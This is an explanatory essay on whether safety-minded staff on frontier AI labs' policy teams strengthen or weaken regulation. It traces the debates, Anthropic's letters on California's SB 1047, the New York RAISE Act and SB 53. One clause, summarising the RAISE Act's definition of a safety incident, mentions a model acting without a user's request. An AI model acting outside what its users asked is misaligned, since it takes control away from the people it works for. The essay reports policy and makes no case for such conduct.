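# Zvi Mowshowitz and LessWrong critics on whether AI lab policy jobs help or harm

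## What lab policy teams do and how the dispute over joining them began

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Each employs people to deal with governments, and some of them took the job because they believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They hope to influence the company and, through it, the law. Critics answer that these employees may instead help weaken the law, because staff known to care about safety improve the company's reputation among lawmakers, and its leaders then use that reputation to argue for weaker rules.

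The dispute mixes the question of whether a company lobbied badly on a particular bill with whether a particular person should work there. Proof of bad lobbying does not settle the second question, since the company might have lobbied worse without that person.

Most of the argument has taken place online. Zvi Mowshowitz writes Don't Worry About the Vase, a newsletter with long weekly posts on AI, which he also publishes on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that came from the same movement, gives career advice and runs a job board. Much of the early criticism concerned its recommendations.

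### What the teams do

A lab policy team reads draft bills, works out what the company can accept, writes up its positions and proposed amendments, and presents them to legislators and their staff. Other industries call this government affairs, or lobbying. Frontier labs also employ governance teams that develop ideas on how the state should regulate AI, which is unusual for a regulated industry. *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance*, an essay posted on the EA Forum on 29 July 2024 and also published by Dominik Hermle on Substack, explains this historically. Before ChatGPT, hardly anyone outside the labs and universities knew enough about the technology to think about regulating it, so the labs became general centres of expertise. Governments and think tanks have since begun to catch up.

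Technical safety researchers, unlike policy teams, study the models themselves, for instance how to make them follow instructions reliably or how to read what goes on inside them, and a company can sell the more reliable product that results. Other staff write internal safety rules, often called a "responsible scaling policy", which set out the tests a model must pass and the precautions the company must take before release. The company's leaders can drop these rules whenever they choose. Policy teams deal with legal duties that carry penalties, where the company's interest can differ from the public's. Some jobs involve both internal rules and outside policy. A governance manager at Google DeepMind, for example, may turn outside standards into internal compliance practice and also deal with standards bodies and industry coalitions.

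### The credibility argument

The critics of 2024 made their case in pieces, across several posts and comment threads. Put in order, it has four premises:

1. People who worry about catastrophic AI risk join lab policy teams.
2. Lawmakers and safety advocates trust the company more because those people work there.
3. The company uses that trust to weaken binding rules.
4. The staff cannot change the company's position enough to make up for this.

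If all four premises hold, the safety-minded recruits leave the law weaker than it would have been without them. Some of the premises are easier to check than others.

*AI policy in the US government*, a 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours, mentions that graduates of a governance course run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact have gone on to join policy teams at frontier labs.

The claim about trust is harder to establish. A researcher would have to show that legislators gave a lab's objections more weight because of who worked there, not because of its technical knowledge or money. Interviews with legislative staff might show this, as might a comparison of how one office treated the same objection from Anthropic and from Meta, which had not expressed the same concern about catastrophic risk. The early threads contain only hearsay. A commenter under Hermle's essay had heard from people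 in Washington and the EU that Anthropic opposed regulation more plainly in private than in public, and another had heard that it used its standing as a "safety" company to pressure other safety-minded groups. The first commenter had tried to get details on the record, but the sources declined.

The claim that companies weaken rules can at least be checked against documents. Letters, proposed amendments and successive drafts of a bill show what a company asked for and what it got. Anthropic's letters on SB 1047, the California safety bill of 2024, are an early example. The documents do not show whether trust in the company's staff was the reason for a change, since a legislature may accept an amendment because the company is large or because the amendment is good.

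The premise about influence is the hardest to test, because it depends on what the company would have said without these employees. Internal drafts, accounts from former staff, or a shift in the company's position after several of these employees left would help, but outsiders rarely see such material. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) records in its revised version that until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Yet the premise matters a good deal, because the other three establish only that the jobs do some harm, which a large enough influence inside the company would outweigh.

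### The first complaints

In early 2024 a writer who posts as Remmelt published *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* on LessWrong and the EA Forum. One of Remmelt's four reasons for opposing such research at the labs was "safety-washing", the idea that looking serious about safety helps a lab recruit idealistic researchers, market its products and lobby politicians. This is an early form of the credibility argument, applied to researchers who might have no contact with politicians.

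Remmelt then criticised 80,000 Hours for listing positions at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety on its job board, complaining that some looked like "policy lobbying roles or engineering support roles". Remmelt also reproduced an email sent to the organisation nine months earlier. It predicted that the labs would use their alignment work (research on making AI systems do what people intend) to avoid harder safety mandates. The complaint about lobbying jobs has less support than it appears to, because none of the four positions the email singled out as remote from safety was a policy job. They were IT support, full-stack software engineering, technical product management and prompt engineering. 80,000 Hours took down one listing, for a software engineer, because it seemed more focused on capabilities (making models more powerful) than the original advertisement had.

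Benjamin Hilton, who had written 80,000 Hours' article on lab jobs, replied that the organisation disagreed. He said it listed the jobs because it thought working at a lab, even in a non-safety role, could be the best career step for some readers. He also pointed to its published material on how company policy roles can build a career and do good directly, and on their downsides.

The article had guessed that many of the top labs would lobby for measures that reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), but lacked the staff to work out what to ask for. Remmelt replied that this was naive, because technology companies employ lobbyists to open markets and escape restriction, and AI companies should be expected to do the same until they show otherwise. Neither side had a record of actual lobbying to test its view against. If Hilton was right, an extra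 policy employee would supply something the lab wanted and lacked, but if Remmelt was right, the same employee would make an ordinary corporate lobby more effective.

Another commenter asked whether a recommendation from 80,000 Hours gives the lab some of the organization's reputation for wanting people to do good. If so, part of the lab's credibility comes from the community that sends the recruits, and no single recruit can withhold it by declining a job. Remmelt had similarly argued that the choice is partly collective, because a whole community would notice if the career advisers stopped endorsing lab jobs.

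### Mowshowitz on the 80,000 Hours podcast

Mowshowitz discussed lab jobs in episode 184 of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, released on 11 April 2024. He told the host, Rob Wiblin, that the organisation's guidelines on the subject were "very wrong". He accepted that a person could reasonably do safety research at a lab after checking that the lab does real safety work and will not use the results to advance capabilities. He also thought a job at Anthropic was worth considering for someone who investigates the company independently and will quit if asked to do something harmful. He rejected building the next frontier model to gain career capital (skills, contacts and reputation) or to have a good influence, comparing it to working for the tobacco company Philip Morris so as to do good later.

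Wiblin asked Mowshowitz about alignment jobs and then about "any general role", and they went on to discuss safety research and capabilities work. Mowshowitz did not address policy roles in this exchange, so the interview does not give his verdict on lab policy teams. His main objection to capabilities jobs, that the work itself is destructive, does not obviously apply to someone who drafts comments on a bill.

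Mowshowitz's doubts about influence apply more easily to policy jobs. He said that a newcomer who plans to change colleagues' minds spends years among enthusiasts and holds stock options that reward a change of view. He said such people usually learn not to be too loud and wait for a right moment that never comes. Wiblin was more hopeful about persuasion from inside, since nobody yet knows how dangerous AI is and opinions can still change, but he agreed that most people with a minority view at a company never argue for it. A policy employee who stayed quiet would fail to change the company's position while still lending it their credibility. However, Mowshowitz was speaking from his general view of organisations and gave no examples from policy teams.

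### From leaving for government to "corporate lobbying"

That same week *AI #60*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, reported that OpenAI had fired two former members of its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, for allegedly leaking information. Daniel Kokotajlo had also left, saying he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it neared human-level AI. In response, a LessWrong writer called Akash argued in April 2024 that this was a good time for lab employees to consider quitting for government or policy work. Akash wanted everyone on a lab governance team, and many technical researchers, to spend at least two hours considering their alternatives and to think very seriously about leaving. Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer, went further in October 2026, when he urged safety-minded staff to leave.

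Akash argued that a person might achieve more in government than at a lab. Lab staff had already thought a great deal about advanced AI, and competition limited how far they could act on their conclusions, whereas governments were still unsure what to do. One commenter raised the risk of "evaporative cooling", in which earnest people leave and the labs keep only those who do not worry. Akash accepted the concern but thought that pay, speed and excitement already kept too many safety-minded people at the labs. Another commenter saw nothing dishonourable in staying until a government offer came with a start date, because governments hire slowly. These points do not depend on the credibility argument, since a person might do more in a ministry even if their good name as a lab insider does the law no harm.

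In an essay that July, Hermle argued that frontier labs need enormous investment, and that investors will not fund a company that might give up profit for safety. In Hermle's view, policy work at such a company is therefore corporate lobbying, whatever the staff intend. Executives can veto a strong proposal or deny a team resources. Even employees who are not cynical may hold back without being told to, out of "anticipatory obedience", to protect their salaries, shares and future influence. Hermle also argued that because nonprofits and officials think highly of these employees, their suggestions get less scrutiny than lobbying does in other industries, where a campaigner who went to work for the corporate side might be accused of betrayal.

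This gives a mechanism for three of the four premises, all except the fact of recruitment. But it is an argument from incentives, and the main example of investor power, Microsoft's part in restoring Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, concerns control of a company rather than a bill. A lab driven by profit might still accept a modest rule that costs it little, and a persuasive employee could matter in such a case. Hermle exempted technical safety research from the criticism, arguing that labs want safe products too. Remmelt disagreed and thought the research itself did harm.

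### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours published its article on lab jobs in June 2023 and revised it heavily the next year. Arden Koehler posted the new version to the EA Forum on 30 August 2024 and explained that events since the first version had made the organisation more concerned about such jobs. The revised article's verdict is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours thinks a lab job is the best option for some readers, but that other lab jobs may be extremely harmful. It recommends some governance research and advocacy roles, along with technical safety, information security and writing internal safety rules. It tells readers to avoid most other positions, including communications, unless they trust the company's leadership enough to feel "awesome" about helping it succeed.

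A lab policy job fits awkwardly into this scheme because it is both advocacy and corporate communication. In a footnote about this, 80,000 Hours says that governance staff often do useful work and credits them with contributing to the US executive order on AI. But it concedes part of the critics' case by saying readers should worry about a conflict of interest, since a company is shaping the rules for itself and its competitors. 80,000 Hours also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

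80,000 Hours advises people who take a lab job to keep friends and savings outside the company and be ready to quit. The alternatives include the UK AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (its American counterpart), and think tanks such as RAND. In 2026, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* also told people already at the labs, including policy staff, that they have rare influence which may soon disappear. Its examples include OpenAI employees whose concerns about the company's political activities led to "clarifications and commitments", and Jade Leung, who went from leading governance at OpenAI to being chief technology officer of the UK institute. The first example counts against the premise that staff cannot change a company's behaviour, though 80,000 Hours does not say there what OpenAI committed to. Leung's career suggests that lab jobs can also help by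 leading to jobs in government.

Government jobs have drawbacks too. 80,000 Hours recommends US government AI policy work to people who are suited to it, but most federal jobs require citizenship and many are partisan. The organisation also thinks the risk of accidental harm is higher than on most other governance paths. One harm it lists is suggesting that the risks are under control when they are not. Critics make a similar argument about safety-minded people at labs.

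### Replaceability and an invented example

Defenders of inside work often reply that somebody will do the job anyway. This raises the question of replaceability, meaning who would take the post if a safety-minded person declined it and what the replacement would do. A commenter answering Remmelt argued that the replacement would be less skilled and less interested in safety, and that the safety-washing would continue, only a little less effectively. Someone on LessWrong replied similarly to *Do you work at an AI lab?*, which calls for lab staff to quit.

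When a job is harmful, 80,000 Hours gives little weight to the argument that someone else would do it anyway. An offer suggests that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate, and doing harmful work better causes more harm. Mowshowitz added that labs hire every sufficiently talented researcher they can find, so a recruit displaces nobody. This is less likely to be true of a policy team, which probably has a limited number of posts.

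The reply also supports both sides of the dispute over policy jobs. A safety-minded candidate would push harder for safety inside the company than a conventional lobbyist would, but the reputation that makes the candidate valuable to the cause would also make the company's lobbying more credible.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects compete. Suppose a lab will either oppose a safety bill or stay neutral. With a conventional lobbyist, it has a 20% chance of staying neutral. The bill has a 60% chance of passing if the lab is neutral and a 20% chance if the lab opposes it, so its overall chance is 0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 20% = 28%. A safety-minded insider raises the chance of neutrality to 25%, but also makes any opposition from the lab more persuasive.

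| Who holds the post | Lab goes neutral | Bill passes if lab is neutral | Bill passes if lab is opposed | Bill passes overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional lobbyist | 20% | 60% | 20% | 28% |
| Insider, large credibility effect | 25% | 60% | 17% | 27.75% |
| Insider, small credibility effect | 25% | 60% | 19% | 29.25% |

If the insider's reputation cuts the bill's chance of passing under opposition from 20% to 19%, the hire still helps, but a cut to 17% makes the hire slightly harmful. The break-even point is about 17.3%.

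The model leaves out several possibilities. A lab might support a bill, in which case the insider's reputation would help it pass. It might also let a bill through after removing the penalties, which would appear in the table as a success. If the rival candidate were another safety advocate with similar views and standing, both effects would shrink towards zero. Even in this simple model, whether the insider helps or harms depends on a difference of two percentage points in how persuasive a lab's opposition is, which nobody has measured.

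## The fight over SB 1047 in 2024

Critics and defenders of lab policy jobs had little actual lobbying to argue about until California took up SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. As Mowshowitz recalled in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* (2024), it attracted little attention at first, then drew a burst of objections on Twitter and Substack.

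### What the bill would have required

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. No existing model was that large, according to Scott Alexander's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* (2024), which summarised Mowshowitz's reading of the text. Developers of such models would have had to write a "safety and security protocol", a plan for testing the model and keeping it from causing mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

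As the bill stood in July 2024, safety tests had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance that developers had to consider. The state could have sued for large penalties over an inadequate protocol even if nobody had been harmed. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and made large cloud providers check the identity of customers who bought a lot of computing power.

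Mowshowitz thought SB 1047 was a good bill. He later described its main requirement as modest, since a company had to choose a set of precautions, publish them and follow them.

### Anthropic's July letter

Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's state and local policy lead, signed the company's letter of 23 July 2024 to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to do so if the committee made every change on its list. It said it "may or may not" support the bill if the committee made only some of them.

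Anthropic's main request was that the state be allowed to act before any harm occurred only if a company had failed to write, publish or implement a protocol, if it had made materially false statements about one, or if there was an imminent and catastrophic risk to public safety. The company would decide what went into the protocol. If a catastrophe happened, the protocol's quality would help determine whether the company had taken reasonable care, so a company with a poor plan would be more likely to be held liable.

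Under the July bill, the attorney general could have sued a lab for penalties if the tests in its published plan were too weak to give reasonable assurance of safety, even if the lab had followed the plan honestly and the model it released had so far hurt nobody. Under Anthropic's version, the state could not have sued that lab unless a disaster was imminent, and the weak tests would have counted against the lab only after a disaster happened.

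Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting the company's own scaling policy, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. A state office that had never built a frontier model might well order the wrong tests. This argument deserves some weight because it came from people who had tried to write such a policy. The case for relying on liability instead is weaker. A company cannot pay damages larger than its assets, so the threat of liability loses force for the largest disasters, which were the subject of the bill.

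The letter dismayed many readers on LessWrong and the EA Forum. One wanted proof that it was genuine, because the text had come through the San Francisco Chronicle rather than from Anthropic, and found the passage on deterrence especially worrying. Another shared a Vox article that accused the company of trying to weaken the bill. On the EA Forum, a commenter asked for the best defence of the letter, having not yet heard one from anyone in the AI safety community. The commenter understood Anthropic's purpose to be gaining influence and arguing for safer policy, which the letter seemed to undermine.

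### What the committee changed

The committee passed the bill on 15 August with significant amendments, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* (2024). *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) reports that Wiener called the proposals he had accepted "very reasonable" and believed they addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry.

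| Anthropic's request | The bill after the amendments |
|---|---|
| Before harm, act only over a missing protocol, false statements or imminent catastrophic risk | Partly granted: penalties require harm or an imminent threat, but court orders remain available for the whole bill |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Granted, though some of its powers moved to the Government Operations Agency |
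| Make the quality of a protocol a factor in liability | Granted |
| Cover a fine-tuned model (an existing model that another developer trains further) only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Largely granted, with a $10 million threshold |
| Drop the identity checks on cloud customers | Refused |
| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report an incident | Refused |

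The change to enforcement differed from Anthropic's proposal. *Californians Tell Your Reps to Vote Yes on SB 1047* (2024), a post by supporters on the EA Forum, summarised the change as barring the attorney general from seeking civil penalties without harm or an imminent threat to public safety. By that summary, penalties became harder to obtain than under Anthropic's proposal, which would also have let the state act against a lab that published no protocol or lied about it. But the attorney general could still ask a court to order compliance with any part of the bill before harm occurred. The lab with thin tests would have faced no fine, though a judge might have told it to improve them.

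Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* (2024) credited Anthropic with many of these amendments. He saw many of the changes as pure improvements, but thought a few big compromises in line with Anthropic's letter had somewhat weakened the bill's protections.

Anthropic soon described the new text as halfway between the old bill and its own proposal, but Mowshowitz disagreed. In *SB 1047: Final Takes and Also AB 3211* (2024), he went through the letter and found that the company had won three of its six major requests outright and most of two more, losing only on cloud customers. Of its nine minor requests, it had won five, partly won three, and lost on the reporting deadline. Weighting the requests by importance, he put Anthropic's success at 75% or more. Part of the disagreement seems to be over whistleblower protections. Anthropic listed its complaint that they were too broad among those the legislature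 had not addressed, whereas Mowshowitz's count implies that it had mostly got what it wanted.

On either count, Anthropic's letter had a large effect on the bill's text, but this does not show that the company's reputation for safety was the reason.

### Two letters in August

Amodei signed Anthropic's letter of 21 August 2024 to Governor Gavin Newsom. He wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. He thought companies like his could manage the burden. His remaining worries included the attorney general's power to seek court orders and the role of state-regulated auditors. He also wrote that national security risks might in theory be a federal responsibility, but that Congress would probably not act in time.

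In a four-page letter, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models because of their importance for national security and American competitiveness. Mowshowitz agreed that a federal law would be better and called this argument one of the best real criticisms of the bill. However, he did not expect Congress to pass such a law, and he could find no provision in SB 1047 that OpenAI had identified as harmful. He asked whether the company would support an identical federal bill.

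He also pointed out that OpenAI was backing another California bill, AB 3211, which would have required companies to label AI-generated content. OpenAI said states had a role to play on such issues. Supporting AB 3211 while opposing SB 1047 can be consistent, since labelling images has less to do with national security than preventing a weapons attack does. But Mowshowitz objected that AB 3211 would also have set rules for the whole country in practice, so OpenAI could hardly object to state regulation of AI as such.

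Mowshowitz was much warmer about Anthropic. He thanked Amodei for the August letter, which he thought was accurate except for the word "halfway", and said its details would have been consistent with a full endorsement. His opinion of the company's conduct had improved since its earlier letter, but he still objected to its policy. He found it baffling that a company expecting powerful AI soon was so afraid of any enforcement before harm occurred. He wished Anthropic were a company from which such a letter would be "disappointing", but he was grateful for the company as it was.

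Mowshowitz preferred Anthropic to OpenAI more for its candour and detail than for its effect on the bill. OpenAI opposed the bill without changing its wording, while Anthropic's constructive engagement produced the weaker text. Anthropic then helped the bill in a way that OpenAI did not. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued, in a comment Mowshowitz quoted, that a frontier company had now said the bill would not be a disaster, which undercut opponents who claimed it would.

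LessWrong readers had mixed reactions to the August letter. One was "really happy" to see it and found its concerns fair, but wished Anthropic had endorsed the bill and suspected that conflicts of interest partly explained why it had not. Another complained, correctly, that the letter covered only misuse. In July, Anthropic had also warned of AI systems acting destructively on their own.

A third reader could not see how Anthropic could expect catastrophic dangers within one to three years yet reject both early enforcement and a state office to monitor them. Someone replied with two possible explanations, but was not sure of either. Anthropic might expect only the largest labs to have dangerous models at first, and believe it could contain its own. Or it might think a state agency would be too weak to help, and want the defence and intelligence services involved.

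People also disagreed about whether the letter counted as support. One commenter observed that letters to a California governor normally have "support" or "oppose" in the subject line, and that Anthropic's had neither. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who then led its policy work, had said that it "isn't an endorsement".

### The veto

The bill passed the Senate 32 to 1 and later the Assembly 48 to 16, according to Scott Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* (2024). Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported, as did several Democratic members of Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

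Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest models and might create a false sense of security, since smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He also wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. If he meant this, Anthropic's amendments had moved the bill away from what he wanted, because they reduced the state's power to act early.

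Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (2024), did not believe Newsom's explanation for the veto. Newsom had earlier expressed concern about a chilling effect on the industry, which a broader bill would have made worse. Mowshowitz thought the likelier reasons were concern for innovation, industry lobbying and Newsom's presidential ambitions. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* (2024) attributed the veto to pressure from technology companies. In a poll whose wording the sceptical policy writer Dean Ball had helped to draft, 62% of respondents supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

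### Amodei's account two years later

On 7 December 2026, Amodei posted on X the defence that the EA Forum commenter had asked for in 2024. He wrote that Anthropic had quickly concluded the bill would almost certainly be vetoed unless at least one large AI company became neutral or supportive. Anthropic was not yet large enough to count, he said, and the big companies detested this bill far more than most legislation. He therefore looked for a compromise, spending hours a day for several weeks rereading the bill, talking to other companies and studying the views of sceptics such as Ball. He sketched several alternative designs, discussed them with the bill's backers, and wrote most of the July letter himself.

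By his account, Anthropic then tried to persuade the rest of the industry to soften its opposition and nearly succeeded, but the other companies decided the amended bill was still too strict. Anthropic thought that with any further concessions, the bill would no longer be worth supporting. Amodei sent the governor what he now calls a cautious letter of support, and called him to repeat the message.

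The veto is consistent with his forecast. Anthropic gave the bill qualified support, the large companies stayed opposed, and the bill failed. But one veto doesn't show that the bill would have become law if Google or OpenAI had been neutral, particularly if Newsom was weighing his own career or the objections from members of Congress. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building frontier models in California, had said in August that the state should probably pass the bill. If xAI counts as a large AI company, the condition Amodei describes was arguably met and the bill still failed.

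People at the time were less sure of the outcome than Amodei says Anthropic was. Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket gave the amended bill a 46% chance until 17 September, when Newsom's remarks about a chilling effect cut it to 20%. Ball thought the veto had been obvious from then on. These odds were for the amended bill, so they are weak evidence about the original, which Amodei is fairly sure could never have become law.

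No redrafting of the compromise could satisfy opponents who objected to having the law at all, whatever it cost companies to comply. In *SB 1047 is Amended* (2024), Ball accepted that the new text would be among the lightest ways to deal with foreseeable harms, if such harms were foreseeable. He did not think they were, and he wanted lawmakers to respond to known facts rather than predictions. Amodei's claim that the industry nearly came round depends on private conversations that none of the other companies has described in public.

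He criticizes safety advocates most harshly. He says many of them misunderstood the politics, pushed too strong a bill and turned it into a fight between camps on social media, and so unintentionally helped create a lasting coalition against regulation. In his August 2024 letter, he had already told Newsom that the bill attracted so much opposition partly because its proponents "underrated" the need to avoid needless burdens until very late.

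Mowshowitz rejected that explanation when he read the letter. He blamed a well-funded disinformation campaign by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others, most of whom, he thought, would have fought any bill. The response to Anthropic's own letter partly supports his view. Although the letter was hedged and followed weeks of concessions, one prominent opponent called for a boycott of the company, and the investor Garry Tan warned that its customers would notice. Amodei recalls an investor making a mafia-style threat against him. If opponents treated such hedged support as betrayal, a gentler bill might have made them just as angry.

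The supporters weren't a narrow group either. They included Hollywood's main actors' union, as *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story* (2024) recounts, and a majority of Republicans in the poll that Ball helped to word. Advocates may still deserve some of the blame, since heated posts can harden opponents who were already hostile. But Amodei offers only his impression, with no evidence that separates the advocates' influence from the industry's own motives.

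### What the policy staff contributed

Dempsey signed the July letter, but if Amodei wrote most of it, the signature is weak evidence of who chose the requests. Another state policy lead, however much they cared about safety, would probably have sent the committee much the same list. This supports the critics' premise that staff cannot change a lab's position. It also weakens their charge against the individual employee, because the letter's authority came from the company and its chief executive and would have been the same with different staff.

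Amodei may be understating what others did. He mentions the lawyers who turned one of his designs into a formal proposal, but he does not say where the judgement behind the whole strategy came from, that the bill would fail without a neutral large company. Policy teams exist to give this sort of political advice. If employees supplied it, they shaped the letter without drafting any of it.

A chief executive also doesn't spend weeks on every bill. In the same post, Amodei says he had not read the federal text that leaked from Anthropic in 2026. Staff presumably have more freedom on such documents than they had on SB 1047, so the California case probably understates their usual influence, good or bad.

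More than 120 employees of frontier AI companies publicly supported the bill. *SB 1047 Was Vetoed but Public Commentary Now Can Assist* (2024), an EA Forum post, quotes the sponsors' list of backers, which includes them alongside academics and unions. An engineer at OpenAI or Google could sign as a private citizen and lend the bill some of an insider's authority. A member of the policy team would have found that much harder, because their job was to present the company's position to the same legislators.

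## State laws and the case for working inside, 2025 to mid-2026

Less than nine months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York's legislature passed a frontier AI safety bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #57* dates its passage to 12 June 2025. Only one state senator voted against it. Anthropic's public comments started a new argument about whether the company had described the bill honestly.

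### Clark's objections to the RAISE Act

The bill covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on training compute. It would have required them to publish and follow a safety protocol, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have sued over an inadequate protocol before anyone was hurt. Anthropic had asked California to narrow this kind of power the year before.

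Jack Clark wrote in a public thread that Anthropic had given feedback on the bill and still had concerns. He thought key definitions were too broad or unclear, and that a lab might get no chance to correct a deficient safety plan before the state acted. He expected the 72-hour deadline to produce needless reports and distract labs from bigger problems. He also warned of multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called "a real risk to smaller companies". Alex Bores, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, replied that parts of the thread were misleading and that it repeated a falsehood lobbyists were spreading about startups.

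Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2025) goes through the bill clause by clause and quotes enough of it to show that Clark's claim about smaller companies was wrong. A model counted as a frontier model only if it cost more than $100 million in computing, or if it was distilled from such a model (trained to imitate it) for more than $5 million. The duties applied only to developers whose computing costs totaled more than $100 million. Lawfare noted that Amodei himself later gave the RAISE Act as an example of a law that spares smaller companies.

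Clark had a better case on the size of the fines. The maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and Mowshowitz lists no lower maximum for minor breaches. A developer barely covered by the bill could in theory have lost a tenth of its training budget over a small mistake, although Bores said courts reserve maximum fines for severe violations. Clark was also right that the bill gave labs no clear chance to fix a plan before being fined. Bores argued that a right to correct problems would make enforcement "effectively toothless".

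The complaint about incidents is partly right. Events such as the theft of a model, or a model acting without a user's request, counted as incidents only if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". That excluded ordinary glitches, but the bill did not define how large an increase mattered. The reports would have been easy to write. A lab had to give the date, the reason the event qualified and a short description, and Mowshowitz wrote an example in two sentences.

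Mikhail Samin, a frequent critic of Anthropic on LessWrong, wrote that no good theory of change for the company was compatible with its "opposing and misrepresenting this bill". The charge of misrepresentation fits what Clark wrote about smaller companies. The charge of opposition goes further than Clark's thread, in which he listed concerns but did not ask for a veto, while at least one technology trade group did. Samin then told people working on capabilities at Anthropic to stop. This follows if the main excuse for building dangerous models there is that the company will use its position to win good laws. Samin did not tell the policy staff to stop, and the same reasoning does not settle their case, because a better policy team could restore that excuse.

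Mowshowitz strongly supported the bill, though he thought it insufficient. *RTFB* does not mention Clark, but Mowshowitz criticised him twice that month over other statements. In *AI #121 Part 2* (2025), he objected that Clark had responded to a California report on AI policy by dwelling on the burdens of transparency rules. He accepted that Anthropic might have reasons to keep quiet in public, but not that it had reasons to volunteer unhelpful remarks. He called its communications on regulation, mostly Clark's, "profoundly disappointing", and said he would make his dissatisfaction known if he worked there.

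The other criticism, in *AI #122* (2025), was of Clark's testimony to Congress. Clark said he expected truly transformative technology by the end of 2026. When Representative Ro Khanna asked about making safety tests mandatory, Clark replied that this was good in theory but that standard tests had to come first, ideally within a year. Mowshowitz thought Clark should have said yes. He suggested that the law could require each company to choose and run its own tests and to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation run tests too, with common standards added later.

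In June 2026, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework called for mandatory testing, which fits Clark's timetable fairly well and counts against the suspicion that "too early" meant never. But it doesn't explain why labs should have had no duty to test in the meantime, and the RAISE Act would have let them design their own tests, much as Mowshowitz proposed.

Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act ...*, reported that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the bill the legislature had passed with California's new law, SB 53, almost word for word. The version she signed in December "harmonizes directly with existing rules", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Clark had asked that state laws be narrow and focus on transparency, so he got roughly what he wanted. It is unclear whether his thread helped, because Andreessen Horowitz was lobbying against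 the bill, and Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that one industry group had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in the state that year.

### Samin's longer post and the duty to speak up

Samin later broadened the charge in *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy*, accusing Anthropic's leaders of misleading people, of letting their positions move closer to OpenAI's, and of "lobbying to kill and water down regulation" that employees across the industry supported. Samin also claims that in December 2024 Clark pressed Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, for federal preemption of state AI laws.

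If that is true, it fits badly with Amodei's account of 2025 and 2026, in which Anthropic spent heavily to fight off the worst attempts at preemption. But the claim depends on Samin's sources, and one commenter thought no one could evaluate it without knowing what Obernolte already wanted. If Obernolte was already planning a preemption bill, Clark may have been discussing its terms. Notes of the meeting, or an account from Obernolte's office, could settle this.

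Another reader agreed that Anthropic had done various "shady things" worth listing in one place, but thought the post was written to lower trust in the company rather than to understand it. The reader added that leaders sometimes have to change their minds. An OpenAI employee made a similar defence of both companies. A third reader complained that 80,000 Hours had sent people to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, and that the community had now been fooled twice.

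Samin's post also contains a point in favour of inside work. Samin writes that Anthropic's staff broadly share the values of effective altruism, and that the company has to appear to follow those values to keep its staff. That gives employees some leverage, but only over conduct they know about, and most of a company's engineers never see what its lobbyists tell a congressman.

In a LessWrong thread about Anthropic, one commenter argued that employees have an obligation to object if the company's leaders advocate against regulation, because anyone who supports an organisation as much as its employees do must check what it is doing in the world. The commenter allowed that staff might already be objecting, in which case they had probably met the obligation. The other person in the exchange wrote that AI safety people often hold strong and rather arbitrary views, and that it had sometimes been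 good that Anthropic's leaders did not face more pressure from staff.

This duty falls most heavily on the policy team, whose members know what the company asked for and can compare it with what the company says in public. They can object in a meeting before a letter goes out. Outsiders will probably never hear of those objections, so they can't tell from a policy team's silence whether anyone on it disagreed.

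### SB 53 and the laws that followed

Anthropic had meanwhile endorsed SB 53, Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier safety law, on 8 September 2025. Newsom signed it that month. According to Anthropic (2025), the bill would require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on those risks before releasing powerful new models, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. A company that broke the commitments in its own framework could face fines.

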